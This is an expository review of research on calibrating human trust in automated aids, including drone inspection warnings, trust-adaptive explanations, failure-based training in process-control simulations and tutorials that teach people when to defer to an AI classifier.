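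The software cannot observe trust, so it treats pressing "Auto" as a sign that the operator expects the automatic check to do better than they would. If manual inspection is more accurate in the current weather, the software flags the choice as a mistake.

The warning appears just after the operator presses "Auto" if that choice and at least one of the previous two are flagged. In a storm, an operator who presses "Auto", "Manual", "Auto" gets a warning on the third choice, while one who presses "Auto" at only every third checkpoint never gets one. The rule also doesn't depend on how large the difference in accuracy is, so it would warn an operator who is one point better than the check as readily as one who is 35 points better.

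### Six clear checkpoints and then a storm

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online and asked them to inspect 22 checkpoints in eight and a half minutes. The instructions said the automatic check was very reliable, though its reliability could vary with the weather. After three practice checkpoints, participants inspected six in good weather, where the check was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm darkened the screen and the check's reliability fell to 50%. An indicator in the corner showed the reliability throughout. Participants never learned the correct answers.

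One group got no cues. The others each got a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a speech balloon that read "This choice might not be a good idea." The table compares the first six checkpoints with the tenth to fifteenth, which were all in the storm.

| Cue (participants) | Manual checks, good weather | Manual checks, storm | d′ in storm | Correct in storm |
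|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (28) | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle (18) | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone (22) | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Speech balloon (29) | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone (19) | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

The group without cues made slightly more manual checks in the storm than before it, but the increase was not significant. The increase was significant in all four groups with cues. However, only the speech-balloon group made significantly more manual checks in the storm than the group without cues, and its d′ was also significantly higher.

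Okamura and Yamada think the words worked best because they mentioned the choice, whereas the other cues only signalled that something was wrong. The tone also had to be heard over the thunder. Participants may simply have obeyed the message, though. "Auto" was always the worse option in the storm, so participants who followed the message without changing their opinion of the drone would have produced the same results. The experiment recorded choices rather than opinions, and the cues stayed on until the end, so it cannot distinguish obedience from better-calibrated trust.

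Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, although in the storm the speech-balloon group was 12 percentage points ahead of the group without cues. The increase in manual checks should have produced a gap of about that size. Manual inspections in the storm were right 86% of the time, so accuracy should be about 58% with 22% manual checks and about 73% with 63%. The warning therefore probably did improve the inspections, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

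The analysis leaves out 78 of the 194 participants, who steered the drone away from the route and did not inspect 15 checkpoints in time. This happened after Okamura and Yamada had assigned participants to groups, so the remaining groups may differ in ways unrelated to the cues. All five groups behaved alike in good weather, which somewhat reduces this concern.

The time limit may also have encouraged people to press "Auto". Okamura and Yamada expected the flight between checkpoints to take 10 seconds, an automatic inspection 10 seconds and a manual one 15. At that pace, using "Auto" for the six clear checkpoints and "Manual" for the other 16 takes 520 seconds, which is 10 seconds over the limit. But a participant still had time for 14 manual inspections, so the limit does not justify making so few.

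### What people learned from an earlier storm

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a companion experiment that helps explain why people ignored the indicator. Its 70 participants had 20 minutes for 24 checkpoints, in three blocks of eight. The weather changed with each block, from good to stormy to good for some participants and from stormy to good to stormy for the others. For each order, one group got the speech balloon and another got no cue. The balloon now also appeared when people under-relied on the check by repeatedly choosing "Manual" in good weather.

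| Share of manual checks | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: no cue | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good: cue | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm: no cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm: cue | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The first row repeats the earlier result. People who had got used to good weather kept pressing "Auto" in the storm, even though most had plenty of time (the average finishing time was about nine minutes). They may still have been hurrying, since the instructions reproduced in Okamura's 2020 dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, made completion time part of the score.

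The participants in the third row never got a warning, but in their second storm they inspected 63% of checkpoints by hand, significantly more than in the first storm or in the good weather between the two. This increase is harder to reconcile with the idea that continuous displays do not work. The speech-balloon group in the larger experiment had also reached 63%. Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 checkpoints had been enough for participants to learn how the system behaved.

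The researchers explain the indicator's failure in the first experiment in a similar way. People may have noticed the drop without working out what it meant for the inspections, and might have worked it out with more time. The practice session had ended before any bad weather, so they had not yet seen the indicator fall. In the vehicle study, by contrast, students who had learned in training what the confidence labels meant did adjust to them. The storm result is therefore better evidence about people who have never seen an indicator fall than about displays in general. The two drone experiments also cannot show whether the indicator helped, because every group had one and people in their second storm could have learned from the weather alone.

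First impressions may also have mattered. In their first storm, people without cues inspected 46% of checkpoints by hand if they had started in the storm, but only 28% if they had started in good weather. Those who started in good weather had already seen eight mostly successful automatic checks. According to Okamura, their instructions also described the check as "almost perfect, close to 100%", while the other groups read only that it was accurate. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the experience. It would be useful to test a group that practised in a storm, saw the correct answers afterwards and then worked without cues, but Okamura and Yamada did not include one.

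More manual checks did not clearly lead to better inspections. In the groups that had two storms, d′ went from 0.53 to 0.67 without cues and from 0.88 to 0.73 with them. These estimates are noisy because each person had only eight checkpoints, so they do not rule out a benefit. For the storm that followed good weather, the conference paper gives a d′ of 1.29 with cues and 1.02 without, while the dissertation gives a smaller difference, 1.25 with cues and 1.12 without.

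The evidence that cues reduce under-reliance is weaker. When the first storm cleared, manual checks fell significantly with cues, from 45% to 22%, but not significantly without them, from 46% to 32%. Okamura and Yamada tested each group separately and did not compare the two drops, which differ by only nine points in groups of 14 and 21 people. There was also little accuracy to gain. In a preliminary test, 32 people working by hand were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in the storm, while the automatic check was right 88% and 50% of the time. Moving 23% of the good-weather inspections to "Auto" would therefore raise accuracy by about one point, so a warning about under-reliance would be useful here mainly for saving time.

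### Warnings during continuous flight

In the pothole task, people make a decision at each checkpoint, so their choices are easy to count. In a third experiment, Okamura instead had people fly a simulated drone along a 10-kilometre course with an autopilot they could override at any moment. The software recorded every 0.12 seconds whether the pilot or the autopilot was in control, and treated the pilot as relying on the autopilot if it had been flying for more than half of the last 12 seconds. The autopilot's success rate was 93% in the first stretch of good weather, 69% in a storm and 91% afterwards. In a separate test, people who flew entirely by hand had a success rate of about 80% throughout.

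The analysis covered 32 people. Those without cues flew by hand 67% of the time before the storm, 69% during it and 57% after it, so their main mistake was interfering with a good autopilot. Those with cues did so 51%, 74% and 48% of the time. They also stayed closer to the course, with an average error of 2.4 metres against 3.5, though the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). The autopilot alone would have strayed by 2.7 metres, which suggests that the pilots without cues might have done better had they left the controls alone.

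The pilots could watch the autopilot fly whenever they let it, so a lack of evidence cannot explain much of this under-reliance. Forty percent of participants said they took over when the drone seemed about to leave the course. Okamura concludes that the drone's visible behaviour affected trust more than the reliability indicator did. A pilot who takes over at each small deviation never sees whether the autopilot would have corrected it.

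### Predicting whether a cue will help

The detection rule counts wrong choices but doesn't account for what the user has seen the AI do. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, point out that someone who has watched an AI fail on one kind of image will probably distrust it on similar images, but not necessarily on others. Before each task, their method, Pred-RC, predicts how likely the user is to give the task to the AI with and without seeing its confidence. It shows the confidence figure only if doing so should bring the user's likelihood of relying on the AI close enough to the AI's chance of success to justify the interruption.

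In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The model predicted a 66% chance that the participant would use the AI if shown its confidence, and a 35% chance otherwise. Showing the confidence would narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's chance of using it from about 50 points to about 20. The software therefore showed it, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

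Fukuchi and Yamada tested the method on CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to tell people from bots. For each of 60 images, participants chose whether to read it themselves or let an AI do it. The AI read half of the images correctly, but its accuracy varied widely with image style. The prediction model learned from 151 people who had seen confidence figures at random moments, and its best version predicted about 82% of their choices. Fukuchi and Yamada then tried Pred-RC with 52 new participants.

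As randomly timed figures became rarer, people became worse at choosing the AI when it would succeed. With Pred-RC, people's choices stayed about as good even when they saw few figures. The comparison is not fully randomised, because the people who saw randomly timed figures were those who had supplied the training data.

The model also made mistakes. One participant saw the AI fail three times in a row, but two images later the model still estimated a 96% chance that they would use the AI. The image had a blue background, which was typical of images the AI usually read correctly, and the model may have given this too much weight. The software showed no figure, and the participant did the task by hand, though the AI would have got it right.

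A bigger problem for a drone operator is that Pred-RC ignores the user's own ability, as Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge. It tries to match the user's chance of relying on the AI to the AI's chance of success. In the pothole storm, that would mean using "Auto" half the time. An operator who is right 79% of the time by hand would then average about 65%, and would do better never to use it. This probably mattered less for the CAPTCHAs, because the AI's estimated chances of success were mostly close to 0% or 100%.

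### Explanations that depend on stated trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people how much they trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients, 30 cases each. Participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the next piece of advice came with an explanation supporting it. If the rating was above 8, the advice came with a counter-explanation giving reasons it might be wrong.

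Doctors' stated trust did predict their reliance on the AI in this setting. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. Showing counter-explanations when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Final accuracy improved in both situations. Showing explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate overall. A weakness of these comparisons is that an explanation can change later trust ratings, and therefore which cases count as low or high trust.

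Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a 10-second pause before the final answer when trust was high. The pause reduced over-reliance without telling people anything new about the advice. The speech balloon in the drone experiments did not describe the automatic check either, so part of its effect may have come from making people stop and think.

The method uses a fixed trust threshold, whether or not the trust is justified. A rating of 9 out of 10 is probably too high for the simulated AIs, which were right 64% to 71% of the time, but it would be reasonable for an AI that was right 98% of the time. Counter-explanations could then lead people to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from records of the interactions, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to identify moments of low and high trust, so a drone operator would have to keep giving trust ratings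 for the method to work.

### What a deployed drone would need to know

In the simulator, Okamura and Yamada set the automatic check's reliability themselves, so their detector always had the correct value for deciding when to warn. A real drone would have to estimate that reliability for the current conditions, which they suggest calculating from models of the sensors and the recognition software. A confidence display needs the same estimate. If it were too high in fog, the display would show the wrong figure and the detector would also fail to warn the operator. When the figure is correct, a warning can help operators who overlook it.

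The drone would also need an estimate of the operator's accuracy in those conditions. Okamura and Yamada suggest measuring this during practice, which would require photographs with known answers. With 20 photographs, the estimate for someone who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 9 points. That is precise enough to compare the operator with the automatic check when the check's accuracy has fallen to 50%. If the check is right 75% of the time, the designer would need hundreds of photographs to be reasonably sure whether the operator or the check is more accurate, and a mistake would produce warnings against good choices. Group averages would not solve this, since an operator who is unusually poor at judging foggy images may be right to press "Auto".

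Choices also don't reveal whether an operator overestimates the automatic check or is just short of time. Okamura and Yamada propose replacing the two success rates with expected utilities, which weigh each outcome by its value as well as its probability, but they leave the choice of values to later work. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) describes a model that simulates how people decide whether to use an automated assistant for visual search in a drone interface and estimates how reliable they think the assistant is. These estimates resembled people's own ratings. A detector could use such estimates to distinguish operators who overestimate the automatic check from those who are short of time.

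A drone with all this information could choose between "Auto" and "Manual" itself. Okamura leaves the choice to the operator because the operator is responsible for the outcome. But the drone could still preselect the option it estimates to be better and let the operator change it, without waiting for two wrong choices. Okamura's experiments did not compare the warnings with this simpler design.

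## Experiments that let operators experience failures in training

Okamura and Yamada gave people three practice checkpoints before the real inspections. If an automatic check is right 90% of the time, the chance of no errors in three tasks is 0.9³, or 73%, so most people would finish practice without seeing the check fail. A trainee needs 29 tasks for a 95% chance of encountering at least one error, because 0.9ⁿ first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the trainee needs 299 tasks.

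These figures hold only if errors come at random and the trainee recognises every one. A trainee who recognises only half of the 90% check's errors needs 59 tasks. If the errors cluster in storms, a trainee who practises in clear weather will see very few of them. Trainees also need more practice when an AI can fail in two ways. If half of the check's errors are missed potholes and half are reports of holes that do not exist, each kind occurs in 5% of tasks, and a trainee needs 72 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing both.

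An operator can inspect 72 photographs in an afternoon, but some supervisors deal with events that come minutes, weeks or years apart. Their training can't rely on failures happening by chance, so the trainer has to introduce them deliberately. Much of the evidence on this method comes from process control, in which operators watch a largely automatic plant and step in when something breaks.

### Training with missed alarms

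Several of these experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Software keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits, and the operator has to find and repair faults such as a leaking valve. An automated aid raises an alarm when a fault occurs and proposes a diagnosis.

The aid can therefore fail by staying silent, which can lead to an omission error, or by naming the wrong fault, which can lead to a commission error. Operators can check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then shows its reading for ten seconds. The clicks record how much each operator checked. Researchers in this field call too little checking *complacency*.

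Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this task and analysed the results of 23. On the first day, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. At that pace, a student using a 90% reliable aid would need almost three hours of practice to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one natural failure, and more than seven hours to have the same chance of seeing both kinds.

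The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half the students but failed to report two of the ten faults for the rest. The second group had to write down every fault they found, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so they could not overlook the failures.

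The 100-minute test followed in the same session and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

In the quiet periods before the first nine faults, students who had experienced missed alarms made about 19 checks a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only read the warning. When the aid missed its first fault, eight of the ten students who had only read the warning failed to notice before conditions became critical, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced missed alarms. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant.

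By the second missed fault, the difference had almost disappeared. The omission rate was 22% in the warned-only group and still 18% in the group that had experienced failures in training. One live failure had apparently taught the warned-only group what the other group had learned in practice. The benefit of the training was to prepare people for the first failure, which in a real plant may be the one that causes the accident.

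The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Across both groups, 74% ordered the repair that the aid wrongly proposed for the last fault, even though the aid had already failed to raise an alarm twice during the test. Because both groups had experienced those failures, comparing them on the last fault is less informative. But the groups had also checked the first nine diagnoses to the same extent, looking at about 60% of the relevant readings, before anything had gone wrong in the test.

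### Training with wrong diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues report that Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found the reverse pattern in 2006, in an experiment where the planted failures were wrong diagnoses. Trainees who had experienced these failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that failures were possible, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. The monitoring result came from an exploratory analysis, and the missed-alarm experiment was designed to follow it up.

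In a 2008 study of 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also concluded that rare failures in training reduced complacency, though they did not expect such training to remove it completely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with about 75% in the missed-alarm experiment.

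Training alone cannot explain this difference, although only the first experiment let some people practise with wrong diagnoses. Twenty-one percent of 24 is about five people. Even if all five had been in the half without failure experience, that half's error rate would have been only 42%.

Together, the two patterns suggest that people learn about the failure they practise, not about the aid as a whole. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable in itself, because it is what Lee and See called functional specificity. But it becomes a problem when the aid has a second weakness that training doesn't reveal.

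Distrust can spread from one function of an aid to another, as Muir and Moray found in an earlier process-control study that Bahner and colleagues contrast with their own result. Li and colleagues' participants also became less willing to use an AI's answers after learning that its confidence figures were wrong. The results may differ because operators in the life-support task use a separate routine to check each function. They guard against missed alarms by looking around while nothing is happening, and against wrong diagnoses by checking particular readings before ordering a repair. Practice with one failure may strengthen one routine without changing the operator's opinion of the aid. The missed-alarm experiment recorded behaviour but not trust, so it cannot show whether operators changed their opinion or only their habits.

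Either explanation leads to the same advice for the pothole survey. An operator who has practised with missed holes may watch the road more carefully but still pass on reports of holes that are not there. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of the automation and the ways each can fail.

### One wrong diagnosis at the start of work

A planted failure can also come in the main session rather than in a separate training phase. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey put it at the very start, as a controlled early task. Their 88 engineering students had already learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a 45-minute test. They had then practiced briefly with an aid that was always right, and had been warned that it would later make mistakes.

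For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

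Reichenbach and colleagues found a significant difference between the totals (*p* < 0.03), but it depends on only seven people. Applying a common correction for small counts to their test raises *p* to about 0.05, so the result is promising but tentative.

Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Across the two-hour session, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, against 92% for the others, and the gap stayed about the same. They did not take significantly longer to check. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust.

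If that is right, a trust questionnaire at the end of the session would have made the lesson seem to be wearing off while the operators were still acting on it. But the table gives some reason to doubt this. After five correct diagnoses, the groups with and without an early failure differed by six errors to none, but after 20 the difference was only three to two. The extra checking may have continued without preventing many errors, or the numbers may be too small to show its benefit.

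Bahner and colleagues and Reichenbach and colleagues count how often people followed wrong diagnoses, but they do not report how often people rejected correct ones. The planted failures may therefore have made people better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, or only more suspicious. Real improvement is more plausible here than in a task where people must accept or reject advice on instinct, because the readings in AutoCAMS usually show whether a diagnosis is correct.

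### Checking without noticing

A person can look at the right readings and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In another experiment with the same simulation, Manzey and colleagues gave 56 students either no aid or one of three aids that differed in how much of the repair they handled. Eighteen people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, all of which contradicted the aid.

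Judging by the timing of their clicks, people who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no more time than usual. They seem to have kept checking after they had stopped taking in what the readings showed.

Reichenbach and colleagues tested this idea by stopping the simulation as soon as a person had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asking what the readings had been. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at all the readings. The other five had, but four of them could not recall correctly what they had seen. Three reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, although it had been far too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its advice anyway. Of the 77 who caught the error,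 only four had a similar memory lapse.

This is a problem for judging training by the number of checks, because a course could raise that number without making operators better at spotting a contradiction. Trainers might do better to ask operators to say what a reading shows, or to name the fault before the aid does. The simulation experiments did not test either exercise.

### A test one week later

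In the experiments so far, people faced the test failure within hours of the one planted in training. Another experiment tested 45 people a week after they trained on a similar process-control simulation, and what they had learned still depended on which failure they had practised. They trained for three and a half hours, some with an aid that was always right, some with one that misdiagnosed faults, and some with one that failed to detect them. In the three-hour test, everyone faced both kinds of failure.

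People who had trained with undetected faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had plenty of experience with an unreliable aid, but not with this kind of failure. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to many more operator errors than undetected faults did.

That second result agrees with other process-control work, in which an aid that gave a wrong answer harmed people's accuracy much more than one that stopped working. When an aid stops working, an operator who is watching the plant can still notice a drop in pressure. With a wrong diagnosis, the operator also has to resist a ready but false explanation for the drop. If a trainer has time to include only one kind of failure in a system like this, a wrong diagnosis may be the better choice, although practice with it will probably not make operators watch more closely for missed alarms.

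The different training experiences also led to different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test, probably because all the participants were now seeing the same aid succeed and fail in the same ways. Whether an evaluator found a clear effect of training on trust or none would therefore have depended on whether they measured it at the start or the end of the test. An evaluator could not have told from either measurement who was likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

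### Trust calibration training for drone crews

Planted failures can also prepare people to work with software that acts as a teammate. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied 30 crews that used a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets on the ground. In each crew, one participant planned the route and another operated the camera. Both believed that the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was a researcher in another room following a script.

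The crew members communicated by text chat. The navigator had to tell the pilot about each target and any limits on speed or altitude. The pilot and photographer then had to agree on the flight and camera settings, and the photographer had to report whether each picture was good. Only the pilot could steer the aircraft.

Ten crews received ordinary training, a 30-minute slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission. Another ten received what Johnson and colleagues call calibration training. These crews read in their slides that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes and malfunctions, and that they would need to be persistent with it. In the practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher then prompted the participants to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

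The last ten crews received coordination training, which contained no planted failure. The slides encouraged them to pass on important information, and the pilot set an example in the practice mission by sending and requesting information after 20 seconds, instead of the 60 seconds used with the other crews. The researchers hoped that participants would get into the habit of sharing information before being asked.

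All the crews then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly. In the later ones, the pilot misunderstood messages, flew with the wrong settings and, in a simulated cyberattack, headed for an enemy position while claiming to be on course. Crews also faced equipment failures, such as lost flight data and blank screens.

After the first and last missions, participants rated the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale. Crews with calibration training gave about the same ratings both times despite the failures, and their final ratings were significantly higher than those of both other groups. Johnson and colleagues think the training had prepared people for an imperfect pilot, so its mistakes reduced their trust less. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity showed no significant difference between the groups, so the evidence for an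 effect on trust comes only from that one statement.

This trust may not have been better calibrated. All the crews dealt with the same scripted failures, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with a measure of the pilot's reliability. The ratings could have stayed stable because people saw the mistakes they expected and had no reason to change their opinion, or because they had learned to forgive mistakes too readily.

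The coordination crews handled the pilot's failures significantly better than the crews with ordinary training and photographed targets more efficiently. The calibration crews did neither, although they reported significantly higher trust at the end than the coordination crews. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with pilot failures. Neither helped significantly with equipment failures, which often required the crew to find an unusual route for information.

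Johnson and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from calibration to the structure of the task. Nobody else could fly the aircraft, so participants could either keep working with the pilot or give up. In the pothole survey, an operator who learns that the automatic check fails in storms can press "Manual". The drone crews had no such option, so a more accurate opinion of the pilot gave them nothing different to do. They needed a way to get the right information to the pilot, which is closer to what the coordination crews had practised.

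The type of planted failure may also have mattered. Resending a message works well when the pilot is slow and fairly well when it has misunderstood, but it does not help when the pilot is reporting a false position. The solution to the cyberattack was to contact an outside intelligence channel, which the practice mission had not prepared anyone to do. This explanation is not in the paper, but it fits the results from process control.

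The experiment had ten crews in each group and three pilot failures per crew, so it could have missed a modest benefit of calibration training. The calibration and coordination crews also did not differ significantly in their efficiency scores. The analysis of efficiency appears to treat each target as a separate observation, though the targets came from only 30 crews. This probably makes the advantage of coordination training look more certain than it is.

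### Explaining a malfunction before the drive

In automated driving, too, a warning can keep trust steady when something goes wrong. In one experiment, 47 people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove them along a motorway. Some first learned that large, bright surfaces, such as the side of a white truck, could confuse the car's sensors, and that the car would then slow down and stop at the side of the road. They also experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

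When a malfunction occurred halfway through the main drive, average trust among the people without the explanation fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, then recovered to almost 5.6 by the next measurement. Among those with the explanation, it fell from 5.8 to 5.7. Hearing about the weakness in advance had not significantly lowered their trust before the drive. By the end, average trust in the two groups was almost the same, at about 6.0 and 5.9.

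The informed group had both heard about the malfunction and experienced one, so the comparison does not show which kept trust steady. In an earlier experiment, all 31 participants experienced a stop in practice but received no explanation of the cause. Their trust still dropped from 5.7 to 5.1 when the malfunction came, then recovered. Experience alone was apparently not enough to keep trust steady, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

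The groups that met the malfunction in the larger experiment had only 11 and 12 members. The drop was significant in one group but not the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. Drivers also had little to catch, because the car detected its own malfunction, announced it and stopped safely. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires rather than by observing behavior. A driver who has heard about white trucks may look up from the tablet when one appears ahead, or may relax because the car is supposed to stop by itself, and could give the same trust rating in both cases.

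When someone who expected a flawless car sees it malfunction, it is sensible for them to trust it less, so training does not necessarily need to correct a temporary drop in trust. Trust should recover if the car then works well. The drop is a problem mainly if it starts the loop of distrust and disuse that Lee and See describe.

### Retention and transfer

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent that bias. This is more pessimistic than these experiments might suggest. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because simple practice with a reliable aid gives people no failures to learn from, and the warned-only group in the missed-alarm experiment shows that an instruction alone may achieve little. Planted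 failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and two of the 11 students who had experienced missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test.

How long the benefit lasts is mostly unknown. Bahner and colleagues tested people on the day they trained, the longest interval in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment was about two hours, and the drone crews did everything in one session of about seven hours. Even a week is short for a skill that an operator may need once a year. Within two hours, there is already only weak evidence that people whose aid had failed early were still making fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses.

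The amount of correct advice an operator receives after training may matter as much as the time that passes. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid missed two of ten faults in training and two of 14 in the test. A real alarm might miss one in a thousand. An operator trained to expect frequent failures will at first check more than necessary, and will then have months of evidence that the checks are a waste of effort. Reichenbach and colleagues expected reliable advice to reduce checking in this way, but they did not see it happen over 20 diagnoses, which is not very many.

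Transfer is also hard to test because each person can meet a first failure only once. After that, the test has become training, as the second missed alarm showed. To measure how well practice with missed alarms prepares people for wrong diagnoses, and vice versa, a researcher would have to give different people different first failures and compare them with people who had seen none in training.

Such a test would need far more participants than these experiments had. A researcher needs about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 5%, the size of the effect that Reichenbach and colleagues observed. Three kinds of training and two kinds of first failure make six groups, or about 450 people, and testing half of them after a delay of several months would double the total. To learn how training carries over to a plant, the researcher would also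 need working operators. Nearly all the participants in the AutoCAMS experiments were engineering students who had first used the simulation a day or two before.

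## Experiments with tutorials for AI decision aids

Preparing people for an image classifier's mistakes is harder than preparing them for failures in a process-control simulation, where the trainer plants the failures and knows what they are. A classifier may do well on most road scenes and badly on a few kinds that nobody has listed, and a trainee who sees a handful of its mistakes has to guess what they have in common. Some researchers have therefore tried to generate tutorials algorithmically from records of how the AI and its users perform.

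### Choosing examples that correct the user

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) bases its method on a model of a user who first decides whether to hand each case to the AI. Before training, the user decides by habit, such as handing over any case where their own chance of error is above some threshold.

Training changes the user's habit only for cases similar to the examples they studied. Each example has a lesson ("use the AI" or "answer it yourself") and a range, which sets how similar another case must be for the lesson to apply. The modelled user decides a new case by a vote among the examples whose range covers it, weighted by similarity. If the lesson is "use the AI" for an example with a similarity of 0.9 and "answer it yourself" for one with 0.6, the user relies on the AI. If no example applies, the user follows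 habit. Mozannar and colleagues based this model on psychological research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar past cases.

The software also needs a set of cases with known answers, the AI's answer to each, and an estimate of how often people get such cases wrong. From these it works out whether the person or the AI is the better choice for each case. It then tries every possible example and range on the simulated user, keeps the one that removes the most errors, and repeats this until the tutorial is long enough.

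Mozannar and colleagues prove that if the designer requires all the cases within an example's range to have the same best choice, this step-by-step search achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size. The proof applies to users who learn as the model assumes, and real users may not.

The best examples depend on the user as well as the AI. An AI mistake teaches little to someone who would have answered that case alone. In one set of simulations, the users were more accurate than the AI but handed over too many cases to it. Without teaching, their accuracy was 16.7 points lower than if they had always chosen correctly when to hand over. Thirty examples cut the gap to 6.4 points when the software had information on both the users' habits and where they made mistakes. Removing the information on habits raised the gap only to 6.9 points,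 but removing the information on mistakes raised it to 13.5. A designer therefore needs data on how well people perform without the AI, which operators also need to decide when to intervene.

Each lesson has four steps. First, the user answers a case. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and the choice they should have made. Next, the user sees two contrasting cases that show where the lesson stops applying, along with words typical of the cases it covers. Finally, the user writes a rule in their own words.

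Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers studied nine examples chosen by the new method, 50 had a tutorial based on an older method called LIME, and 50 had no tutorial. The AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions. Workers with no tutorial could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the other two groups had to decide without seeing it.

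Average scores were almost the same with the new lessons (58.2) as with no lessons (57.6), on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. The taught workers scored higher than the untaught workers on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but lower on questions they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). Handing over questions at random would have scored about 46.7, so the taught workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which ones to hand over. The untaught workers could see the AI's answers, so the comparison doesn't show what the lessons added over no help at all.

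Only 25 of the 50 workers with the new lessons wrote rules that named the right topics, compared with 14 of 50 with the LIME tutorial. Those 25 scored 62.8, while the other 25 scored 53.5. The lessons may explain some of this gap, but people who write careful rules probably also read the passages more carefully. Even workers with the right rules often failed to follow them, scoring only 53.4 on the questions they handed over.

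### Regions described in plain language

Half of the workers could not put the pattern into words, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software write the rules. Their method looks for groups of similar cases in which people would do better if they used the AI differently.

The software starts with people's answers without the AI and their choices, before any training, about when to use it. An embedding model turns each case into a list of numbers, which places cases with similar content close together. The software then searches this space for regions, each defined by a centre, a radius and an instruction to use or ignore the AI. It favours regions where the instruction would remove many of people's current errors, and penalises those that are very small, very large or too mixed for one instruction to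 suit most of their cases. After finding one region, it searches for the next as if people had already learned the first lesson.

In the following invented example, people have to say whether each of 1,000 road images contains a traffic light. The search has found two regions.

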